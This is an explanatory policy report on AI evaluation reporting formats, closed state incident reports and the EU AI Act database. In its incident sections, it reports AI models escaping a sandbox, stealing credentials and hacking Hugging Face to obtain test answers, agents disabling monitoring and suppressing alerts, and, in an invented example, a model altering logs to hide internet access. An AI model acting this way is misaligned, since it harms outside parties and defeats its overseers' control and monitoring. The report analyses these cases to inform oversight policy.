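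*EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combines these records with descriptions of the tests and models in a 28-field schema. Its software matches different names for the same model, such as "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4", to one stable identifier, which the state laws do not require. It also places every score on a path with up to five levels. For example, GPT-5's score of 0.994 on MATH, a family of mathematics tests, is its accuracy on the advanced questions of one version, MATH-500, as reported by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The cards flag missing settings, thin documentation and conflicting scores, and show whether a result came from the developer. They do not check for random seeds or hardware details, which someone may need to repeat a test exactly, and they omit decisions made during the evaluation process, such as pilot runs.

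Despite the similar name, *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) is a separate proposal for a short summary of one model. Each card lists the kinds of input and output tested, the languages tested, and each capability or safety test with its metric, prompting method and score. It also names any outside evaluator and gives the risk they assessed, the result and a link to their report. If those fields were filled in, the reporter who wanted to know which models had outside biological testing could find out from the cards. The format has no columns for the number of attempts or the uncertainty of a score.

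STREAM covers much more of what a reader needs to judge a test for dangerous capabilities. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. A report should explain the threat, state which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out, and give an example question. It should identify the exact model version, the safeguards active during testing, and the elicitation method (the prompts, tools and other techniques evaluators used to get the model's best performance). It should also give the number of runs, the uncertainty, a human or other comparison, and any notable disagreement about what the results mean. However, STREAM is a checklist with a reporting template that a company can satisfy entirely in prose, so someone would still need to turn the criteria into data fields.

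*Blueprints of Trust*, by Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues at the software company Red Hat (2025), focuses on what happens after release. It proposes "open system cards", which software would generate in JSON each time a company builds a new version of its system. A card lists the system's components, the known hazards and the safeguard against each one, and the flaws the company has fixed. Each hazard has an identifier, such as ASH-2025-0142, and a changelog links the hazard to the version that addressed it. This would help with the unannounced revisions that Zhu found in California frameworks. However, the proposal does not include test settings or uncertainty among a card's essential components. Companies would also assign their own hazard numbers until a central body existed, and the proposal acknowledges that these could overlap.

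Researchers have measured how completely existing reports would fill four of these formats. *Blueprints of Trust* offers no comparable measurement.

| Format | Material checked | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Every Eval Ever | Results in 31 source formats, each weighted equally | Model name 100%; sample count behind the uncertainty 30%; service that ran the model 27%; temperature 23% |
| Evaluation Cards | About 50,000 combinations of model, test and metric | 96.5% lack at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test |
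| Evaluation Cards | Documentation of 635 benchmarks | Median 10.7% complete |
| EvalCards | Gemini Flash 2.0, 13 capability scores | None with a metric or prompting method; safety section empty |
| STREAM | OpenAI's o3, two biology tests | 11 of 20 and 8 of 22 applicable criteria at least partly met |
| STREAM | Claude Opus 4, best-reported test | 11 of 23 |
| STREAM | Gemini 2.5 Pro, best-reported tests | 5 of 19 |

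The STREAM figures come from *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025). All three researchers also helped write STREAM, and the companies published their reports before the standard existed, so low scores are not surprising. The more useful finding is that the companies left out different things. Between them, the three reports at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, which suggests that most of the standard is practical.

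Reuel and colleagues also compared 180 pairs of models and tests for which both the developer and an outsider had reported results. The developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' entries contained 16.6 percent of them on average. The import software may have missed some settings that developers had disclosed in PDFs. Illinois's clause addresses this kind of problem, where a company discloses information in a form that a database can't use.

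### One test result as a structured record

OpenAI's system card for o3, a model it released in April 2025, includes a score on the Virology Capabilities Test, in which models troubleshoot laboratory protocols. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio created the test. The result is old, but it can be compared with SecureBio's later test of the same model, which used a different method. The record below draws on Reed and colleagues' analysis of the card.

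| Field | Entry | State of the card |
|---|---|---|
| Model identifier | OpenAI o3 | Named |
| Test version | Virology Capabilities Test, early variant; one correct answer per question | Answer format stated |
| Elicitation method | Incomplete | Full procedure missing |
| Number of attempts | Needs its own statement | The score could come from one run or an average of many |
| Score | 59% | Given |
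| Uncertainty | Blank | No labelled confidence interval |
| Evaluator | OpenAI, using SecureBio's questions | Given |
| Safeguards on or off | Needs its own statement | The score does not reveal whether the model refused any questions |
| Human comparison | Human baseline score | Given |
| Example question | Blank | Missing |
| Result that would have changed the conclusion | Blank | Missing |

Someone filling in the record would have to look for the number of attempts and the state of the safeguards in the card's general description of its methods, and write "not stated" if they are missing. "Not stated" is better than an empty cell, which could also mean that nobody looked.

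The test version matters most here because it changed how o3 compared with its predecessor, o1. Both models scored 59 percent on OpenAI's version, which suggested that o3 was no better at this work. SecureBio then tested both with its recommended, harder format, in which a model must select every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 percent while o1 scored 35 percent. The easier format had probably reached its ceiling and hidden a real improvement. SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 card appeared, so OpenAI could not have warned readers about the difference.

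Giving the answer format its own field would let software keep the 59 and the 44 in separate columns, so readers would be less likely to conclude that o3 had become worse.

### Objections to structured reporting

Putting scores in a table can make different tests look comparable, and specialists can run into this problem too. Reed and colleagues redrew Google's chart, adding human experts' scores to compare with Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Their caption acknowledges that the human scores on the virology test came from a harder format than the model's. Batzner and colleagues cite a larger discrepancy, in which different evaluators reported scores of 63.7 and 48.8 for LLaMA 65B on the same general-knowledge test because they had used different testing software.

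Defenders of schemas reply that a good record shows such differences. A table that lists the answer format and testing software gives readers a reason to be careful that they wouldn't get from two bare numbers in separate PDFs. This is right in principle, but it works only if people fill in the fields, and the measurements above show that they mostly do not. Publishing scores in JSON without the settings could make misleading comparisons easier than they are now. If Illinois ever defines "machine-readable", it would do better to require a few settings with each score than the scores alone.

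Machine-readable data can accompany prose instead of replacing it, which answers another worry, that a form leaves no room for reasoning. Companies often judge a model's risk from many pieces of evidence together, and scores alone cannot explain why they discounted one test or gave weight to another. Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose generating a readable document from the same file that software uses, and STREAM has a category for how the company interpreted its results. Under Illinois's clause, a developer can still publish as long a system card as it likes.

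The complaint about box-ticking is harder to answer. STREAM measures the quality of the reporting, not of the test, so a company could describe a weak test in full and satisfy nearly every criterion. Reuel and colleagues note that forms and checklists have placed a heavy burden on evaluators, few of whom have adopted them. Their own system therefore collects most of its data automatically. It also assigns no grades or rankings, which gives companies less reason to fill in fields for show but removes much of the pressure to fill them in at all. A short list of compulsory fields would probably be a reasonable compromise, provided nobody treated a complete record as evidence of a good test.

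Some details could help an attacker. A sample question might reveal how to solve a problem in making a pathogen, and a full account of elicitation might show how to get dangerous answers from a model. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that companies leave out the sensitive details, give them to an independent body such as a government AI safety institute, and publish a statement from that body. For sample questions, Reed and colleagues suggest redacting the pathogen's name. Illinois already allows redactions for public safety. Its auditors will be able to see the unredacted text, so from 2028 an auditor could conceivably provide such a statement.

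Sidhpurwala and colleagues also appeal to the history of open-source software, where publishing code exposed flaws but led to faster repairs. The comparison is weaker for biology, because a company can patch a program but cannot recall published instructions for making a pathogen. They do recommend keeping exact attack methods private. Most of the missing fields, such as confidence intervals and the number of test runs, are harmless because they would probably not help anyone build a weapon.

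Companies may also want to keep their elicitation methods from competitors. Private review would work there too, but outside researchers could not repeat the test.

### What readers can verify without the model

Structured records let outsiders check a company's claims against each other. Software can find a score outside the possible range, or two different scores for the same model under the same settings. It can count the blanks in every company's reports, so readers don't have to spot missing safety tests themselves. It can also compare versions. Batzner and colleagues let no one overwrite an accepted record, and they handle errors through explicit corrections and retractions. A company that followed the same rules could not quietly replace a score.

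None of these checks can establish that a score is right. Batzner and colleagues reran fourteen tests on three models and compared the answers one by one with published results. On one test, the published answers from Pythia, an openly available model, were blank and had scored zero, while the new run produced real answers with low but non-zero scores. The original record could still have passed every format check, because zero is a valid score. On another test, the two runs had used different sets of questions even though both followed the same recipe. The researchers found these problems because they could run the models and had the individual answers. Even then, they caution that a schema cannot always show why two results differ when details about how the model was run are missing.

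Outsiders may have neither the questions nor enough access to rerun a danger test on a closed model. They cannot tell from a file whether the evaluators tried hard to elicit the model's abilities, or whether the company released the version that was tested. Independent results are rare in general. In Reuel and colleagues' data, 98.2 percent of model-test pairs had a score from only one party. Where several organisations reported the same measure, just over half of the comparisons differed by more than the researchers' 5 percent warning level, although their method ignores ordinary variation between runs.

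The Illinois audit does not fully close this gap. The auditor must receive all materials reasonably necessary for the audit and must report on the company's compliance and internal controls, but the Act does not require the auditor to rerun any test. An auditor could confirm that OpenAI's records support a score of 59 percent and still have no reason to discover that a harder version of the test would have separated the two models.

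## Incident reports filed with states and closed to the public

California has taken reports of critical safety incidents since January 2026, a year before New York and Illinois. All three states close the reports to the public.

### One report's path through California

Suppose a developer finds that a model it uses internally has been hiding its actions from the software that monitors it. The developer must first decide whether this is a critical safety incident. In SB 53 the California Legislature recognised four kinds:

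- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the trained numbers that determine its behaviour, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

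Only the fourth covers events that have not yet hurt anyone, and the hidden actions in this example would have to fit it.

The developer first decides whether an event qualifies, without any state official taking part, and files nothing if it concludes that the event doesn't. A large developer that wrongly fails to report an event risks a penalty, but the Attorney General would have to learn of the event some other way, perhaps from an employee. SB 53 protects staff who work on these risks if they report a violation or a serious danger, and it also closes their reports to the public.

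If the event qualifies, the developer must report it to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes the online reporting portal as confidential and open to submissions from the public as well as developers. The office must review developers' reports but need not review those from the public.

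For the invented incident, a developer could fill in the four required items like this:

| Required item | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| Date | 3 March 2027 |
| Why it qualifies | Deceptive techniques against the developer's monitoring |
| Short, plain description | A model altered its activity logs to hide attempts to reach the internet |
| Associated with internal use? | Yes |

The four items the statute requires in a report do not include the model's name, the cause, the damage or the repair, but they are a minimum, and the office can ask for more. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to, so an account written in the first two weeks could be the only one the state gets.

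The office or the Attorney General may pass the report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or another state agency, after strongly considering the risks to security and trade secrets. The report is exempt from the California Public Records Act, which gives people a right to see state records, so a journalist who asks for a copy can expect a refusal. The exemption covers the whole report, including the date, and never expires. The exemption does not stop the developer from publishing its own account.

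The public's only official source on these incidents will be an annual report that Cal OES must send to the Legislature and the Governor, with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed. SB 53 does not expressly require Cal OES to post the report, but the office keeps a web page for such documents, *Reports to the Legislature*. In August 2026, that page listed nothing on AI incidents and the portal's page gave no count of filings, so nobody outside government could tell whether the system had received any reports in its first eight months.

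The first annual report may also be late. SB 53 requires reports "beginning January 1, 2027", which is looser than a deadline. The office has a poor record with its after-action reports, which review the response to a disaster. A California Legislature analysis of AB 2475, a bill on these reports, found 23 unfinished, some dating back to 2017. LAist quotes a legislator's complaint that the report on the 2018 Camp Fire came out ten months after the Los Angeles wildfires started. The comparison is limited, because a table of AI incidents should take far less work than a review of a wildfire.

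The totals could also miss incidents. As in Illinois, a developer can meet its reporting duty by following any federal rule that California designates as equivalent, even if that rule doesn't require a report to the state. The totals could therefore fall even if incidents haven't become less common.

### Shorter deadlines in New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois give developers 72 hours instead of 15 days, but their annual reports start later.

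| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty in force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident occurred |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| First annual report | From 1 January 2027 | Expected in 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |

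In Illinois, the reporting period starts when the developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, which makes it harder to delay a report by calling an investigation unfinished. The state's annual report must also include other information relevant to frontier model safety and any recommended changes to the Act, so it could be more useful than a count of incidents alone. But an incident from January 2027 may not appear in the Illinois totals for two years, and by then the developer will probably have replaced the model.

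Illinois exempts more records than California because it creates more of them. Its exemption covers incident reports, internal-use summaries and employee reports, as well as any unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers that reach the state.

### Whether OpenAI had to report the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack is a good test of the reporting laws because much about it is public.

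OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment whose only link to the outside was an internal service that fetched software packages. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, then moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test and broke in, partly with stolen credentials.

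Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed five days later that its models were responsible. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) compared the event with the definition of a critical safety incident, which is the same in all three states, and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it.

Three of the four categories are easy to rule out. There were no reported deaths or injuries, and no sign of damage near $1 billion. The models did escape OpenAI's control, but loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury.

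The fourth category, which first requires deception against the developer, comes much closer to applying. The models bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and sought stolen answers, which looks deceptive. But they may just have used every available means to finish the task. When Arnold and Llerena wrote, public accounts did not show whether the models had tried to hide their actions.

The law's exception for evaluations covers behaviour only in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", where "this behavior" means the deception. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking inside a sandbox, and nothing suggests it wanted the models to deceive OpenAI or attack another company. Arnold and Llerena also read the exception this way. KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but that reading is weaker because it would exempt almost anything that went wrong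 during a test, however far it strayed from the test's purpose.

The last requirement is that the event demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena think this is the hardest to meet, because the attack did limited damage and fell far short of killing dozens of people. The opposing argument is stronger than they allow, because the statute defines catastrophic risk partly by the route to disaster. Two of its three routes are a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control, and the July attack involved both. But this doesn't establish that a disaster on the statutory scale had become materially more likely, so a careful lawyer could advise either way.

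If OpenAI had to report the incident and discovered it no later than the day of its announcement, California's deadline was 5 August at the latest. A 72-hour limit would have expired by 24 July. The public announcement came before both dates. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, but because the reports are closed, outsiders cannot tell whether it filed one with California.

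Arnold and Llerena see a circular problem in the definition. The report is supposed to give an agency the details it needs to judge whether a model was deceptive or whether the risk has grown, but a developer has to settle both questions before the duty to report applies.

A later episode may fit the fourth category better. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That is close to the statute's language about subverting monitoring, and internal use is not an evaluation. OpenAI could still argue that the agents were not deceptive or that catastrophic risk had not increased.

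### What people learned without a state report

Almost everything the public knows about the July attack comes from the two companies, outside investigators and the press. Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that AI-assisted monitoring had flagged the intrusion and that the company had reconstructed it from a log of more than 17,000 events. It also advised users to replace their access tokens, the codes that let software into their accounts. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI staff told a security conference in August that the models had worked together through message boards. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had since published a detailed technical report and an independent one.

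A state report that covered the incident would have contained far less:

| Question | Anonymised annual report | Company, independent and press accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Who was responsible? | Removed | OpenAI |
| Which models? | No required field | GPT-5.6 Sol and at least one unreleased model |
| How did they escape? | No required field | Through a flaw in the service that fetched software packages |
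| Were safeguards on? | No required field | OpenAI had switched off the cyber filters |
| Who caught it? | No required field | Hugging Face |
| Was it internal use? | Perhaps, as part of a total | Yes, during an internal evaluation |

These accounts also have weaknesses, because companies choose what to include and facts change between versions. Fortune counted two models, while KQED cited a Bloomberg report of three. Dubach traced several corrections in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. OpenAI added that its models had made limited use of four accounts on outside services, and later said that its Astra model was not involved. Dubach argues that such changes are not a failure if the company dates and explains them, because readers can then see what it knew at each stage. Zhu found that many of the companies' safety frameworks lack this practice.

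The public also learned of a much larger group of incidents through a lawsuit. On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for unfair competition and creating a public nuisance. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI officials told Bonta's office they had lost control of their agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also alleges that the company refused to give details of all of these incidents. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the complaint's description of OpenAI's response to subpoenas, which included blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages.

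No court has tested these claims. In a statement to CBS News, OpenAI called its response to the attack "extensive and transparent" and said the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. The company also points to the two reports and to its new framework for disclosing misaligned behaviour.

If the figure is right, OpenAI had dozens of incidents that neither a public-records request nor an annual total would have revealed. Many may have been minor, and perhaps none met the statutory definition. Anyone trying to work out how often AI agents escape would still want a separate record of each incident.

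### What totals hide when there are few reports

Removing names from the reports and combining them into totals protects companies, but with so few frontier developers, it also removes most of the information. In the invented example below, two of the three developers that could have filed reports filed six between them.

| Date | Developer | Model | Cause | Internal use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | A | A-3 | Flaw in package service | Yes |
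| June 2027 | B | B-1 | Model disabled its monitor | Yes |
| October 2027 | B | B-1 | Model disabled its monitor | No |
| February 2028 | A | A-4 | Flaw in package service | Yes |
| May 2028 | A | A-4 | Flaw in package service | Yes |
| November 2028 | A | A-5 | Stolen credentials | No |

An annual report could reduce them to this:

| Year | Incidents | Associated with internal use |
|---|---|---|
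| 2027 | 3 | 2 |
| 2028 | 3 | 2 |

Developer A went from one incident to three, while B went from two to none. Someone who saw only the totals would miss this change, because both add up to three. A's package service failed three times across two models, so its first repair either didn't work or never happened. Both of B's incidents involved the same model, which a customer might want to know before buying access to it.

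The office could add a column for causes without naming anyone. Readers would then see that package services had failed once in 2027 and twice in 2028, but not whether one company had repeated the mistake or several had each made it. A regulator would want to investigate one careless company, but a flaw in software that everyone uses calls for a warning to the whole industry.

Because there are so few developers, adding more detail soon identifies the company. A line for "one escape from a sandbox, July 2026" would not name the company, but readers could still identify it. To protect anonymity, the office might leave out small categories, which in the early years could be all of them.

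### Voluntary databases

Two public collections of incidents partly substitute for the closed state reports. The AI Incident Database, a non-profit project, takes submissions from anyone. Its editors group the news stories about an event under a single incident number, and each entry identifies the alleged developer, the organisation that used the system and those it harmed. Anyone can download the collection, so a researcher can count incidents by company in an afternoon.

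The OECD runs an incident monitor that uses software to find and sort news coverage. It has also published a common reporting framework that governments and companies could use to describe an incident's severity, the system involved and the kind of harm. The four items in the state laws are too few for states to compare their incidents, but states that adopted such a framework could do so even while the reports stayed closed.

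Both collections depend heavily on journalism, so they record what reporters notice and can confirm. They probably over-represent large American companies and events covered in English. A rise in entries may mean more harm or just more interest in AI. Reporters covered the July attack heavily but published nothing about most of the incidents alleged in the California lawsuit until the state sued.

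Companies' choices about what to disclose add another bias. When KQED covered the attack in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not, either because they had no such failures or because they did not disclose them. A table of incidents by developer would therefore make the two most open companies look the most dangerous. Requiring all developers to report incidents above the same threshold could remove much of this bias, but only if someone outside the agency could see the results by company.

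### Reasons for secrecy

California's constitution requires the Legislature to justify limits on public access to records. For SB 53, the Legislature found that incident reports may contain information that could "threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". This concern is persuasive for the first days or weeks. A report that described the flaw in OpenAI's package service before anyone had fixed it could have helped other attackers. The concern is much less persuasive a year after the repair, and it never applied to facts such as the date or kind of incident. Publication can also protect people, as it did when Hugging Face told its users to change their tokens.

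Trade secrets are a narrower concern. An honest account of an escape might reveal how a company trains or tests its models, but the Legislature could have applied its redaction rule for published documents to incident reports too.

The most serious objection to publication is that companies may be less candid if they expect a report to end up in a headline or a lawsuit. They may write less, or decide that a borderline event doesn't qualify. Mandatory reporting only partly weakens this objection, because the developer is the first to judge whether the duty applies. OpenAI's complaint that California has singled it out shows how a company might come to regret disclosure, though the state alleges that OpenAI disclosed too little. Arnold and Llerena, who share part of this worry, note that companies that volunteer information face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones, and they want clear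 rules on confidentiality. They also think governments should be able to publish information, because outside experts asked many of the best questions about the July attack.

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) define incidents as events that caused harm or could have. They built their framework from a literature review, then examined nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries. The framework treats the reporter's anonymity and the level of harm as separate design choices, so a state could collect near misses in confidence and publish reports of actual harm. The three state laws instead close every report to the public, whatever its severity.

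### Ways to release part of a report

A state could keep each report closed until the developer had fixed the problem, or for a year, and then publish it unless an official found a continuing danger. This would address most of the security objection. It would do less to encourage candour, because a company that feared lawsuits would still fear them once the report became public.

Redacted narratives would be available sooner. NASA runs a confidential reporting system for American aviation and publishes accounts of near misses with identifying details removed. This works because there are enough pilots and flights to make a report hard to trace. A sandbox escape at one of half a dozen AI companies would be much easier to trace, so redaction might protect technical details but could rarely conceal the developer. Publishing the developer's name and redacting the method of attack would be more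 realistic. Regulators already publish the company's name with crash reports from automated vehicles.

A third option is to let vetted researchers read the full reports under a duty of confidentiality, look for repeated causes, and publish findings without revealing any individual incident. The researchers would need to be independent of the developers, and other people could not check their work against the original reports. Even so, this would recover most of the information missing from the invented totals. It seems the best choice for recent or technically sensitive incidents, while the case for publishing older reports is stronger.

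Whichever option a state chose, the form would need more fields. Arnold and Llerena list questions that the July attack raised, including how secure the sandbox was, how long detection took, how quickly OpenAI warned those affected and whether there had been earlier signs. A "short and plain statement" need not answer any of them. Several of the answers could go in structured fields, such as the dates of the breach, its detection and the warning. If every report had included those three dates, a researcher with access could have measured detection times across the industry without reading the narratives.

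### The November 2026 proposals

After the attack, pressure grew in California to widen the definition. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported that OpenAI asked the state in August to amend SB 53. The amendment would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That closely describes what happened to Hugging Face. But the request was for monitoring, and a company can monitor for incidents without telling anyone what it finds.

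Governor Gavin Newsom went further in September, ordering state agencies to recommend ways to make companies report "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*. The recommendations came out on 18 November and drew on advice from the experts Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, they include expanding the reporting of safety incidents to government agencies and cutting the deadline for reporting critical ones from 15 days to 48 hours.

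The wider definition matters more than the deadline because it would remove much of the doubt about events like the July attack and make the annual totals more useful. With 80 incidents instead of one or two, the office could publish tables by cause or severity with less risk of exposing a company, provided the incidents did not all come from the same developer.

Arnold and Llerena would disagree with part of the change to the deadline. They argue that reports of many events, including ones like the July attack, can wait longer than reports of emergencies, so that staff can deal with the problem first. Where reporting quickly might interfere with the response, they suggest a simple notice followed by a full report once the event is over. A 48-hour limit would work well for that first notice, but without a compulsory second report, it could just produce an earlier and thinner version of the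 four-item form.

Neither proposal would by itself open the reports to the public, because both concern what the state receives. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the Legislature on "full incident reporting", and legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. A bill could expand the reporting duty without changing the public-records exemption, which would give officials much more information but add only slightly to what outsiders know.

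### Records requests by AI agents

From 1 January 2027, California's SB 1159 bars AI systems, robots and autonomous agents from making public records requests in their own right. According to Sheppard's *California Government Access Law Amendments* (2026), a law firm note, a person may still use such tools if the volume and frequency of requests are consistent with ordinary human participation. Agencies may use verification tools to check whether a submission came from AI.

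The change does not affect requests for the incident reports themselves, which are exempt no matter who asks. It could affect requests for related records. On its face, the exemption for reports does not cover an existing count of them, a blank copy of the form or the office's instructions for reviewing filings. A reporter can use an AI tool to help request any of these, but a research group whose AI agent sends the same request every week to every agency that might hold a copy could run into the limit on volume.

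A sensible reason for a limit is that software can send requests far faster than staff can answer them. A companion bill, AB 1821, gives agencies ten business days to decide on a request instead of ten calendar days. But people resort to mass requests partly because agencies don't publish records in bulk. If the office posted a monthly count of incident reports, nobody would need an agent to keep asking for it.

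## The EU AI Act: a public database, a summary template and confidential model reports

Under the EU AI Act, access depends on the type of record. Details of high-risk systems will go into a public database, and developers post summaries of their training data on their own websites. Safety reports on the most capable models go to the AI Office, a department of the European Commission, and the public may never see them.

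### What the database will contain

Most high-risk systems fall in fields listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring, education and border control. Under Article 49, a provider (the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name) must register the system before putting it on the EU market. Public authorities must also register their use of such systems. The database excludes AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

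The European Commission's *Annex VIII*, a consolidated text of the Act's list of fields, sets out three kinds of entry:

| Entry | Filed by | Facts that fit a table | Prose and attachments |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk system | Provider | Contact details; trade name; market status; certificate type, number and expiry date; Member States where the system is available | Intended purpose; data used and operating logic; scanned certificate; declaration of conformity; instructions for use |
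| System the provider considers exempt | Provider | Contact details; trade name; market status; legal condition for the exemption | Intended purpose |
| Use by a public authority | The authority | Contact details; web address of the provider's entry | Summaries of the assessments of effects on fundamental rights and data protection |

This is much closer to a schema than anything in the state laws. The provider must also give a trade name and any other reference that makes the system traceable, which serves as a form of persistent identifier. Since each authority must link to the provider's entry, a researcher could look up a benefits-fraud tool and find every public body that had registered it.

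The list has no field for test results. Under Article 13, a system's instructions for use must state its expected accuracy, so the accuracy figure will usually be in an attached document. Anyone comparing the accuracy of 50 hiring tools would have to open 50 sets of instructions. The scanned certificate is less of a problem because its number and expiry date have their own fields.

Article 71 says that the information in the public database "should be easily navigable and machine-readable". Recital 131, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that the public section should be free of charge. Neither text mentions bulk access, and the Act does not define "machine-readable". A website with a search box and one page per system might be enough, although a researcher would have to collect the entries page by page. Providers must keep entries up to date, but Article 71 does not require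 the Commission to keep earlier versions.

Private companies that use high-risk systems do not have to register, although the recital says they may. The database could therefore show that a hiring tool exists and that a city council uses it, but not which supermarkets use it.

### The closed section for police and migration

Article 49(4) puts entries for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control systems in a secure section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. These entries also contain less information than public ones. Providers leave out the data and operating logic, the certificate details and the instructions for use, and public authorities leave out their impact assessments. Statewatch, a group that monitors civil liberties, marks the omitted fields in *Annex II*, its annotated copy of the list of required fields.

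Systems for critical infrastructure, such as software that helps run a water supply, go into national registers instead of the public EU database. Entries on real-world tests are also closed to the public unless the provider agrees to publish them. The European Commission's *Article 71* sets out this exception and the general duty to make the database public.

### What the omnibus changed

A provider can decide that its system is not high-risk even though it is in an Annex III field, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. No authority has to approve the decision. The provider must document its reasons and register the system, but the public will routinely see only the registration.

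The Commission's omnibus proposal would have dropped this registration. *A view from Brussels*, a column from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports that industry largely welcomed the idea, while civil society groups and some legislators warned that it could create an enforcement loophole. Parliament and the Council restored the duty with simpler content, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing.

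The final text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), removed from these entries the short summary of why the provider considers the system exempt and the list of Member States where it is available. If a company claims that its software for sorting job applications performs only a preparatory task, readers will still see which exemption the company relied on, but not its reasoning or which Member States the software is sold in.

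The regulation justifies the cuts as a way to reduce costs while keeping registration, which it calls crucial for public accountability. National authorities can still request the full assessment. The saving looks small because the provider has to write that assessment anyway, and the loss to outside readers is considerable. Researchers will be able to count exemptions by type but will have little basis for judging whether any is justified.

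### Whether the database is running

The database was not running when the omnibus took effect in July 2026. That month, the news outlet Euractiv reported that the launch had been pushed back to mid-to-late 2027 (Henning, 2026, *EU's high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027*).

Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems* records that the registration duty in Article 49 "formally remains applicable" from 2 August 2026. The omnibus postponed only sections 1 to 3 of the chapter on high-risk systems, and Article 49 is in section 5. But the rules that decide whether a system is high-risk are in section 1, and they do not apply to Annex III systems until 2 December 2027. Until then, a provider can reasonably argue that it has nothing to register.

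The database will also omit many older products. If a system is on the market before the date the rules apply, its provider has to comply only after a significant change to its design. Under the omnibus, one unit sold before that date is enough to cover later units of the same model. Providers of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. A researcher searching the database in 2028 could therefore find only a few hiring tools even if many were in use.

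The omnibus attributes the delay in the high-risk rules mainly to late technical standards, which readers often have to pay for, and late preparations by national authorities. Neither seems a strong reason to postpone a register of names, purposes and market status. The Commission already runs a far larger public database of online platforms' decisions to remove or restrict content.

### The summary of training content

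Article 53(1)(d) requires providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The requirement also covers open-source models. The summary is meant to help people such as copyright holders exercise their rights, so it is supposed to be broad rather than technically detailed.

Providers must follow a template that the AI Office published in July 2025. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, describe it as a six-page word-processor document with three parts. In the first, providers identify themselves and the model and give the broad types of training data. In the second and longest, they describe the data's sources: public and private datasets, material scraped from the web, users' data, and data generated by other AI models (synthetic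 data). In the third, they explain how they respected copyright holders' objections to data mining and removed illegal content.

The template has the same questions for every company, unlike SB 53. But many of the answers are free text, and each company chooses its own file format. Blankvoort and colleagues found that this made the summaries harder to score consistently.

The summaries were also hard to find. A provider must publish its summary in the same context as the model, which could mean a model repository, a legal page or a technical report. The researchers used search engines and AI search tools, then looked through providers' pages by hand. By 20 January 2026 they had found four summaries and a similar document from Microsoft that did not mention the legal requirement. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Google and OpenAI had told Euractiv that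 they were still working out what the rules required.

To score the documents, the researchers wrote 242 checks, such as whether the provider had given a contact address. A document earned one point, half a point or nothing on each check, and important checks counted for more. Transparency covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, while usefulness covers whether readers can obtain and understand it.

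| Model | Provider | Form of the document | Transparency | Usefulness |
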